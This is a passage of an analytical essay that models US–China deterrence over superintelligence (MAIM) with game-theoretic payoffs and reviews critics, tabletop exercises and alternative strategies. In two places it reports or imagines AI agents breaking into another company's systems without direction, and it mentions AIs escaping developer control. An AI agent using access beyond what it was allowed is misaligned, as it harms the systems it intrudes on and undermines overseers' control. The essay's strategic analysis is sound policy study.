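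| 0 | 55% | 40% |

The most fearful type always strikes, so each government faces at least a 15% chance of attack. That is enough to make the second type strike, which raises the chance to 30%. The third type then strikes, which raises it to 45%, and even a government that has nothing to fear from the other's AI should then attack. If the most fearful type had a probability of only 8%, the second type could safely wait, and the strikes need not spread to the other types.

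### Whether sabotage disarms the other side

Jason Ross Arnold thinks MAIM could produce this sort of panic. In his "preemptive spiral", each side reasons that the other will attack if it thinks superintelligence is close, that being attacked means losing, and that it must therefore attack first. Each also knows the other is reasoning the same way.

This argument's weak step is assuming that striking first prevents the other side's attack. A first strike on nuclear forces destroys the missiles that would otherwise be fired back, but a maiming attack only destroys datacentres or corrupts a model, leaving the victim's missiles and most of its hackers untouched.

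Suppose a state that is struck can always strike back, so that any attack ends with both sides losing 5. A state that strikes first is then certain to lose 5. A state that waits loses 5 if the other side attacks and less if it doesn't, even when L is 3. Waiting is therefore better at any q below 1, so the spiral never starts.

Reliable retaliation would not remove the threat of attack against a real race, either. A state that was certain of a race would still rather lose 5 by attacking than an expected 7 by letting the race continue. But states would need better evidence before attacking, because the level of suspicion that justifies an attack rises from 29% when the attacker loses 2 to 71% when it loses 5. If retaliation raised the attacker's loss above 7, the leader could race safely.

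Arnold's spiral becomes more realistic if cyberattacks come to depend on AI agents running in the same datacentres as the AI project. Disabling those datacentres would then partly disarm the other side. Secret access to a rival's computer systems is also easy to lose, since the rival may fix the flaw that allowed it without knowing that anyone was exploiting it. Both states would probably tighten their security in a crisis, so a saboteur might have to use its access quickly or lose it. That would give it a reason to strike early even if the strike did not prevent retaliation.

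RAND's criticism depends less on disarming the enemy. In their 2025 commentary, which Mazarr quotes in his later essay, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They expected each side to watch the other's AI development with near-paranoid intensity but not to know when the dangerous moment had come. In the game, this uncertainty raises L for both states even if neither is racing.

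The criticism is somewhat at odds with Mazarr's other claim, that neither country could hit enough targets to stop the other's AI development. If sabotage would achieve little, a state has little reason to rush into it. But leaders may think sabotage works better than it does, and Mazarr writes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality in any strategic balance. An attack that fails to stop a project can also still start a war.

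### The veto held by a state that finishes first

Mazarr also argues that a state that reached superintelligence could block a rival's sabotage. A rival that expected this would have only until then to attack, and it might act on evidence that it would otherwise have taken time to check.

A rival with the baseline payoffs that thinks a race is 60% likely gains 0.7 on average by attacking at once, because sabotage prevents a loss of 7 if the race is real and causes a loss of 3.5 whether or not it is. The rival could instead wait a month for a second report, which would raise an alarm 80% of the time if there were a race and 10% of the time if there were not. If it attacks only after a second alarm, it gains 1.54 on average. But if a real race has a 25% chance of passing out of reach during that month, the average gain from waiting falls to 0.7, the same as from attacking at once. At any higher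 chance, the rival does better on average by attacking immediately.

The leader is also under pressure to move first. If it expects an attack next month and thinks having superintelligence would protect it, the leader has reason to finish developing superintelligence this month, even if that means skipping safety tests.

This argument holds only if sabotage stops working fairly suddenly. Mazarr himself expects superintelligence to emerge in a thousand small steps, in which case the rival's chances would decline slowly and it would have time to wait for the second report. The veto is therefore a stronger objection for people who expect a fast intelligence recursion, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, than for Mazarr.

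### Whether the race or MAIM is the source of danger

Hendrycks and Khoja answer all these objections, like the one about poor visibility, by arguing that the danger comes from the superintelligence race, not from MAIM. They say rational states would escalate anyway if they did not cooperate. To make escalation less likely, they propose agreed escalation ladders, talks about red lines, verification and a clear link between sabotage and specific national interests.

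Most of these measures would help in the two-sided game. Verification lets a state that isn't racing show this to its rival, which lowers the rival's L. Talks about red lines lower q because each side learns what would and wouldn't provoke the other. Schelling supports the general idea in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005, reprinted from 1960). He argues that a country can cooperate with a potential enemy against surprise attack without giving up its own military policy, and may even improve its military position by doing so.

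The American think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the two governments' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Such a channel could help in a crisis even if neither government accepted MAIM.

A crisis may become worse if states follow Hendrycks and Khoja's advice not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), Schelling shows why concern about surprise attack can reverse this kind of advice. Suppose a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, an attacker needs about 200 to leave it with too few. If it has 400, the attacker needs about 800, and if it has 800, about 2,400. A treaty that allowed both sides more missiles could therefore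 be safer than one that allowed them fewer.

Datacentres differ from missiles in that the project they house is itself the danger, so making them harder to destroy also makes a race harder to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja can reasonably accept some crisis instability to keep a race easier to stop, but this instability would come from their advice, not from the race.

How good their reply is depends on what would happen without MAIM. They compare MAIM with "unstructured preemption", which they see as the default, and an escalation ladder and regular talks are almost certainly better than that.

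The comparison is less favourable to MAIM if governments would not otherwise consider sabotage. Mazarr saw no sign that either government was acting on fears of a sudden shift in power, and Abecassis asks why states have not already gone beyond export controls to threaten or sabotage each other's AI development. If they have held back because they are not yet afraid, adopting a doctrine of sabotage might make them afraid. In the two-sided game, lowering L by 1 offsets a 20-percentage-point rise in q. Adopting MAIM would help if it reduced each side's fear of the other's AI by more than it increased the fear of being attacked.

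States might also restrain themselves without threats. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right and both governments come to accept the argument, MAIM would prevent few races and add a danger of false alarms. If each government would hold back only when it trusted the other to do the same, the threat could still be useful in case that trust proved misplaced.

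In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps attributes much of the danger to the long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives, when states may misjudge each other. She argues that faster development could make the situation more stable. MAIM would lengthen that period. Suppose the risk of a war by miscalculation is 1% a month. The total risk would be 21% over two years and 45% over five. If MAIM stretched the period from two years to five, it would have to cut the monthly risk to 0.4% to keep the total at 21%.

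Her argument counts against MAIM only if the danger ends when the uncertainty does. A state that learned for certain that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might be more likely to attack than one that was still guessing. Faster development would also leave less time to check alarms, which could raise the monthly risk well above 1%. But she is right that a deterrent that has to work for longer has more chances to fail, which the defenders' reply leaves out.

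### More than two states

Any country that fears a superintelligence project has a motive to attack it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single national programme, advises the US government to expect threats from any nuclear-armed adversary that thinks the project is close to a decisive advantage. It recommends plans for such a crisis as detailed as the US nuclear war plan in force from 1961 to 2003.

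More watchers mean more false alarms. Suppose four states each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a harmless project is a race. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

Each state would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.3% to bring the total back down to 5%. More watchers also raise the chance that at least one will notice a real race. The table assumes that each state would notice a real race half the time.

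| Who must see an alarm before an attack | Chance of an attack on a harmless project | Chance of an attack on a real race |
|---|---|---|
| The only state watching | 5% | 50% |
| Any one of four states | 19% | 94% |
| At least two of four states | 1.4% | 69% |

Requiring two states to agree would be better on both counts than relying on a single watcher, but it would be hard to arrange. The states would have to share intelligence, and the most frightened one would have to hold back when the others saw nothing. If all four relied on the same leaked document, their agreement would add little evidence, and one forged report could set off several attacks at once.

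A victim of covert sabotage would also find it harder to know whom to blame. This uncertainty matters little for deterring a race, but in a crisis the United States might retaliate against China for something Russia had done. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two countries that a third provokes. A state that had fallen behind both superpowers in AI might welcome such a war.

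Russia has the strongest motive of the major powers to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia has few large AI projects that an enemy could sabotage in return, and it would benefit less from slower AI development than China or the United States would.

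An agreement between the two leaders might not reassure Russia, because if both slowed down together and shared the results, Russia could still end up facing two countries with superintelligence. In the two-sided game, a state with no project of its own has no reason to fear being maimed, so q doesn't matter to it, and it attacks as soon as L exceeds 2. The most direct way to restrain Russia would be to lower its L by including it in inspections or sharing some of the benefits of AI with it. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about when Russia would go to war, security strict enough to rule out both theft and limited sabotage would make war more likely.

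### Private firms as players

The game treats each country as a single player, but an American AI company's interests can differ from its government's. A company that wins the race collects the profits, while the whole country suffers if a rival attacks, so the company may accept a risk of war that its government would not.

Companies can also send signals that their government did not intend. In a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, a leading American company asks the government for direct support after passing a performance threshold that it says amounts to artificial general intelligence. A real company in that position would have reason to exaggerate, because a bigger breakthrough would strengthen its case for support. If Chinese intelligence heard the same claim, it might conclude that China had little time left to act.

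Something like an accidental attack has already happened, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. Both companies are based in the United States. If the victim had been a Chinese AI developer during a political crisis, officials in Beijing might well have mistaken the break-in for the first step on the escalation ladder, and an apology from OpenAI would have been hard to distinguish from a cover story. Agreed ladders and red lines offer little protection against such accidents, because they govern only what states decide to do.

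### What tabletop exercises have found

Abecassis draws on two tabletop exercises, in which people play governments or companies and respond to a developing scenario. He calls them Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. Secret sabotage slowed both the American and the Chinese projects in these exercises, but in his limited sample, spying, cyberattacks and even missile strikes never halted AI development.

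The players in these games settled into something like a long, low-level conflict. They developed AI despite the threat of sabotage, contrary to the hopes of MAIM's defenders, and covert sabotage did not always set off the rapid escalation that Arnold fears.

Intelligence Rising, a game about the AI race usually played by four teams, has produced more violent results. Its developers found that governments which think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Katzke and Futerman quote the explanation that a lagging state "will likely feel justified" in striking because no existing treaty would protect other states' autonomy after the leader had deployed its AI.

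*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots. Participants acted as advisers to the US president in a discussion led by a simulated National Security Advisor. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. The American company's request for support came in the second round.

The participants' advice depended heavily on what they expected the benefits of being first to be. Those who expected a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues also found that participants' views about a first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that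 could undermine crisis stability.

This supports the link between L and the temptation to strike, because the people who most feared a Chinese lead were the most willing to take risks. But the exercise measured what Americans would recommend, so it could not show how China would respond or whether one side's fear would increase the other's.

Michael Swaine helped organize a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026), he recounts that the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. An AI crisis would offer many chances for the same mistake. For example, a company might take its models offline to check them for safety, and a foreign intelligence service might suspect that the company had moved the computing power to a secret recursion.

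Exercises like these can reveal mistakes that planners had not thought of, but they are poor evidence of how often anything would happen. An outcome that occurs in 39% of games has about a 5% chance of never appearing in six. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises, which would help with that problem, but more runs would not correct the assumptions built into a game. If the organizers decide how much damage a cyberattack does, the finding that sabotage never halts a project may just reflect their estimate of s.

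The players also know that nobody will die, which could make them more reckless than real leaders. They have only hours to learn what a government might learn over years. A better test of the defenders' reply would give some groups an agreed escalation ladder and a way to request inspections, give other groups neither, and compare how often the two sets of groups went to war.

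## Alternatives that change the conditions

The published proposals for avoiding a war over superintelligence differ mainly in which quantities of the minimal game they would change.

| Approach | Main changes in the game | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Stay vulnerable and accept inspections | High s, higher d, lower f | The leader refrains and the rival rarely attacks by mistake |
| Draw red lines at chips or datacentres | Higher d, lower f, lower r | The rival sees a violation early |
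| Pool computing power internationally | Higher r and s | States develop AI together and none races alone |
| Make AI projects and society resilient | Lower s and D | The rival has less to gain from an attack |
| Promise heavy retaliation for sabotage | Higher c | The rival does not dare to attack |

Inspections, earlier red lines and pooled computing power are ways to prevent a race. Resilience and retaliation make attacks on AI development less likely without changing its pace.

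### Staying vulnerable under inspection

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay open to sabotage, which keeps s high. Inspections would make a real race easier to notice (raising d) and false alarms rarer (lowering f). In the earlier example with alarms, raising d from 0.8 to 0.95 and lowering f from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces how often the rival attacks from 14% of the time to about 1%.

This position is hard to maintain because each state would gain by secretly protecting its own project. In the baseline game, a leader's payoff is 2 for refraining and 10 for a race that nobody can stop. Inspectors would therefore have to look for hidden defences as well as hidden research, and many defences have an innocent explanation. Under the proposal, companies should guard their models against terrorists, and a rival could not easily tell when that security had become good enough to stop a state.

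The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the proposal's precedent for agreeing to stay vulnerable, lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences. Hendrycks and Khoja need MAIM to last only "some years", so this is fairly encouraging. But missile defences in 1972 were expensive and worked badly, so neither superpower gave up much by limiting them. AI companies, by contrast, have commercial reasons to improve their security, and their own models may make this much cheaper.

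### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis suggests tying the threat of attack to red lines that are easier to observe than a recursion, either the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. These red lines would prevent advanced AI development altogether. His essay begins with a 2023 TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that published the essay. In the article, Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development and wrote that its members should be willing to bomb a rogue datacentre.

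Chip factories and large datacentres are hard to hide and slow to build, so the rival would have better evidence and more time. But an earlier line would also delay other benefits of advanced AI, as Abecassis acknowledges, which lowers r. Suppose r falls from 2 to −2. If d is 0.8 and f is 0.1, the leader then races even if the rival attacks after every alarm. If d is 0.95 and f is 0.01, attacking after every alarm still deters the leader. An earlier line can therefore make up for the lost benefits if it improves detection enough. This is impossible under pure denial (k = 0) if r is zero or less, because the leader would have nothing to lose and would race at any s below 1.

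Abecassis's proposal has become harder to carry out since he wrote it in April 2025. By late 2026, companies had installed enough chips for AI to speed up research considerably. A red line at chip fabrication would leave those chips in use, and a strict limit on concentrated computing power would require companies to dismantle working datacentres. Strategists call forcing a state to give up something it already has "compellence", and generally consider it harder than deterrence. Taiwan also makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a Chinese threat against the American supply would be a threat against Taiwan, and could start the war it was meant to prevent.

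The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, an extension of MAIM, would allow advanced AI development to continue under joint control. An international organisation would concentrate most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities and coordinate safe development there. At first it would make decisions much like the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority after the Second World War.

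If members shared the results, r would be higher than under a ban, and each member could see what happened at the facilities. But a host country could seize a facility and gain a larger lead than it could have built alone, although the other members would know where to strike.

### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", which reverses the advice to stay vulnerable. The United States would lower s by hiding and dispersing parts of its AI infrastructure, defending it against cyber and physical attack, hardening individual sites and building spare capacity.

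He would also protect the rest of society through measures such as safer critical infrastructure, far stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery plans, practice in operating with damaged systems, and work on keeping AI under control. These measures lower D, because a state that can withstand harm from a rival's AI has less reason to stop the rival from building it.

The promises in his strategy are almost the opposite of MAIM's threats. The United States and China would formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and the United States would make this official doctrine. The two countries could cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also use its new AI capabilities with enough restraint to avoid seeming intent on subjugating others.

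Mazarr admits that trust is too low for promises alone to solve the problem. The game shows how hardening could support them. If s is 0.2 and D is 10, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 2 but lowers the rival's payoff by 3.5, so a promise not to attack commits the rival to what it would do anyway. If D is 100, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 20, and the rival has a strong reason to break its promise.

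The strategy therefore depends on D staying fairly low, which Mazarr expects because he thinks progress will be gradual and uneven. He also wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind, and to learn as much as possible about Chinese progress. A government that knows it is close behind has less reason to panic. He expects the main dangers to be separate incidents, such as an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack on infrastructure or an AI that causes harm on its own. Few of the deliberate attacks would come from another great power, and bombing that power's datacentres would not prevent these incidents.

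The two-sided crisis game illustrates why defensive measures might reduce the temptation to strike first. If protecting its society means a state expects to lose 0.5 rather than 1 from the other side's progress, it should strike first only once the chance of being attacked reaches 30%, rather than 20%. If hardening also reduces its loss from being struck first from 8 to 6, that threshold rises to 50%.

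Resilience could also weaken the motive to race. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates the view it opposes with a prisoner's dilemma in which two states receive payoffs of 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Only the order of these numbers matters, according to the paper. If a winner could not dominate a well-protected rival, the 4 might fall below 3, and each state would then prefer to hold back if the other did. If the state that held back alone could also keep more than 2, it would do better to hold back even if the other raced. MAIM also lowers the 4 by making a lone race likely to fail, but it does not protect the losing state if sabotage does not work.

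Frelinger and Mueller call their version "AGI Rideout". They argue that states race all-out because they expect the first to develop AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

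The anonymous online review *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026) says the plan includes dispersal, backup capacity and protection for key personnel. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would help the government respond quickly, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous uses of AI by rivals. The review also lists five assumptions behind an American sprint for AGI that Frelinger and Mueller consider fragile in combination: the United States reaches AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals do not attack, the advantage lasts, and disruption to society stays manageable. If each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, there would be only about a 33% chance that all five held.

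The review finds the plan contradictory because Frelinger and Mueller doubt that a state can tell when a rival is close to AGI, but rely on intelligence to spot dangerous applications. The problem seems less serious than the review suggests. A new weapon usually needs tests, factories and trained crews, all of which leave traces. If the United States overlooks a weapon for a month, it starts work on a countermeasure a month late, whereas a mistake under MAIM could lead to an attack on a harmless project. The review's point is stronger for cyberweapons, which need little visible preparation.

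A bigger problem for both strategies is that some losses may be impossible to withstand. The review warns that if AI improves itself quickly enough, resilience may only postpone a state's strategic irrelevance. Resilience also offers less protection against an AI that escapes its developers' control.

Suppose D is 10, with half coming from the fear of domination and half from the fear of losing control. Countermeasures that removed 80% of the first fear and none of the second would lower D only to 6. With s at 0.7, sabotage would prevent a loss of 4.2 and still be worthwhile. The leader would also have to reduce s below about 0.58 to be safe from attack.

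Some of Mazarr's measures also conflict with one another. He wants transparency about American policy and good intelligence about rivals, but hiding AI facilities makes it harder for China to check that nothing dangerous is happening in them. Spare capacity and visible defences would protect a project with less damage to trust than hiding it would.

Patell and Guest study a promise not to use an AI lead to threaten other countries' survival. Unlike a promise not to attack Chinese projects, this would address China's uncertainty about what the United States intended to do with a lead. But making a large sacrifice at the outset would not make the promise convincing, because an aggressive government would have reason to make the same sacrifice.

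A US government that is sincere about restraint may be replaced by an aggressive one. In Patell and Guest's model, China holds back only if the chance of a restrained United States later turning aggressive is at most the cost of conflict divided by China's loss to an aggressor. With a cost of 3.5 and a loss of 10, China can tolerate a 35% chance. If better protection halved its loss, it could tolerate 70%. The United States might therefore be safer if China were more resilient.

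### Why partial hardening may be the worst position

The safe level of hardening depends on how decisive governments think being first would be. The table shows which values of s lead to each outcome when the leader's gain equals the rival's loss and the other quantities have their baseline values.

| Stakes (G = D) | The leader races and the rival leaves it alone | The leader races and the rival attacks | The leader refrains |
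|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | s below 0.88 | Never | s above 0.88 |
| 10 | s below 0.35 | s from 0.35 to 0.40 | s above 0.40 |
| 25 | s below 0.14 | s from 0.14 to 0.66 | s above 0.66 |
| 100 | s below 0.035 | s from 0.035 to 0.89 | s above 0.89 |

If the stakes are 4, the leader can harden its project as much as it likes without provoking an attack. Staying vulnerable would gain it little and risk false alarms. If the stakes are 25, vulnerability prevents a race at the baseline s of 0.7. A leader that reduced s to 0.4 would end up racing while under attack, and the rival would leave it alone only if s fell below 0.14. If the stakes are 100, almost any attempt at either strategy leads the two states to fight.

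When the stakes are high, hardening prevents an attack by leaving the rival helpless, and the rival then loses 100. Someone who shares Mazarr's view that progress will be gradual has good reason to prefer resilience, while someone who thinks a recursion would be decisive has more reason to prefer vulnerability, provided inspections work.

The leader may still be tempted to harden partway. With stakes of 25 and s at 0.4, racing under attack gives the leader an average payoff of 11, compared with 2 for refraining. That advantage disappears if the attack has more than a 9% chance of starting a war in which the leader would lose 100.

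Hardening is also likely to be uneven, because a company can improve its software security much faster than it can move its datacentres underground. *Against racing to AGI* therefore warns that resistance to cyberattack could leave missiles as the only usable threat. In the earlier illustration, missile strikes have a success rate of 0.8 and cost the rival 9. If D is 10, they are not worth launching, so the leader can race safely. If D is 25, they prevent an expected loss of 20, so the threat can again deter a leader whose moves the rival can see clearly.

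The argument is more convincing when the rival might be mistaken about whether the leader is racing. At D = 25, a rival with the baseline form of sabotage would use it once it thought a race was 20% likely. With only missiles, it would wait until it thought a race was 45% likely, so it would need better evidence. But a mistake would then mean a missile strike on a country that had not been racing. The rival would also have no small attacks to use as a warning, so the leader might not learn that it had crossed a line until the missiles arrived.

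Mazarr would respond by dispersing and defending the sites so that conventional missiles failed too. The rival would still have its most extreme options. In the same illustration, a wider war has a 0.9 chance of stopping the project and would inflict a loss of 50 on the rival, so the rival would choose it only if D were above about 56. Very thorough hardening is therefore safe if the rival thinks it can live with the leader's success, but extremely dangerous if it expects to be destroyed.

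The rival may not wait for the hardening to finish. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that the leader will race once sabotage can no longer stop it, and that D is 10. If the rival does nothing, its average loss is 6. If it attacks now, while s is still 0.7, its average loss is 5.3, made up of 3.5 from the attack itself and 1.8 from races that go ahead anyway. It therefore attacks even though the leader has not begun to race. If the leader were not hardening its project, the rival could wait and attack only a real race, and its average loss would be at most 3.9.

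*Analytical Evaluation Report* raises a similar concern that Beijing might see American hardening as preparation for a breakout. The risk is smaller if hardening begins while China still sees little at stake. At D = 4, sabotage prevents a loss of at most 2.8 but lowers China's payoff by 3.5, so China would let the United States finish hardening. If Mazarr is right that Chinese experts still expect a gradual contest, the safest time to harden is before they change their minds. Hardening on both sides at once would also help, because neither government would be alone in losing its means of sabotage.

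### Promising heavy retaliation

A leader could instead leave its project exposed and threaten to punish any sabotage severely. This raises c, and a government could do it immediately without building anything. The threat could also deter attacks while hardening is under way. In the example above, the rival loses 5.3 by attacking early and 6 by waiting, so retaliation that adds more than 0.7 to its expected loss from attacking would make it wait.

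Mazarr includes a version of this in Resilient Equilibrium. He wants the United States to keep enough different ways of retaliating that no attacker could expect to escape punishment. He compares this to the secure second strike of the Cold War. It does not commit the United States to a massive response to every act of sabotage, a threat that would be hard to believe.

Deterrence is also harder when sabotage is covert. If the United States could identify the saboteur only 30% of the time, each retaliation would have to inflict a loss of almost 12 on the rival to add the expected loss of 3.5 that deters it in the baseline game. Weaker attribution therefore requires harsher punishment, which makes punishing the wrong country worse. Being able to attribute attacks, which Mazarr emphasizes, would help with both problems.

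Retaliation also does not reduce the rival's fear of losing, and at D = 100 the expected punishment would have to exceed 66.5. If both countries made the same promise and each believed the other, each could race without fear of sabotage, but the danger of losing control of the AI would remain. A strict promise to punish any sabotage would also leave little room for accidents. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American developer on their own, Washington would have to either retaliate for something Beijing had not ordered or show that its promise had exceptions.
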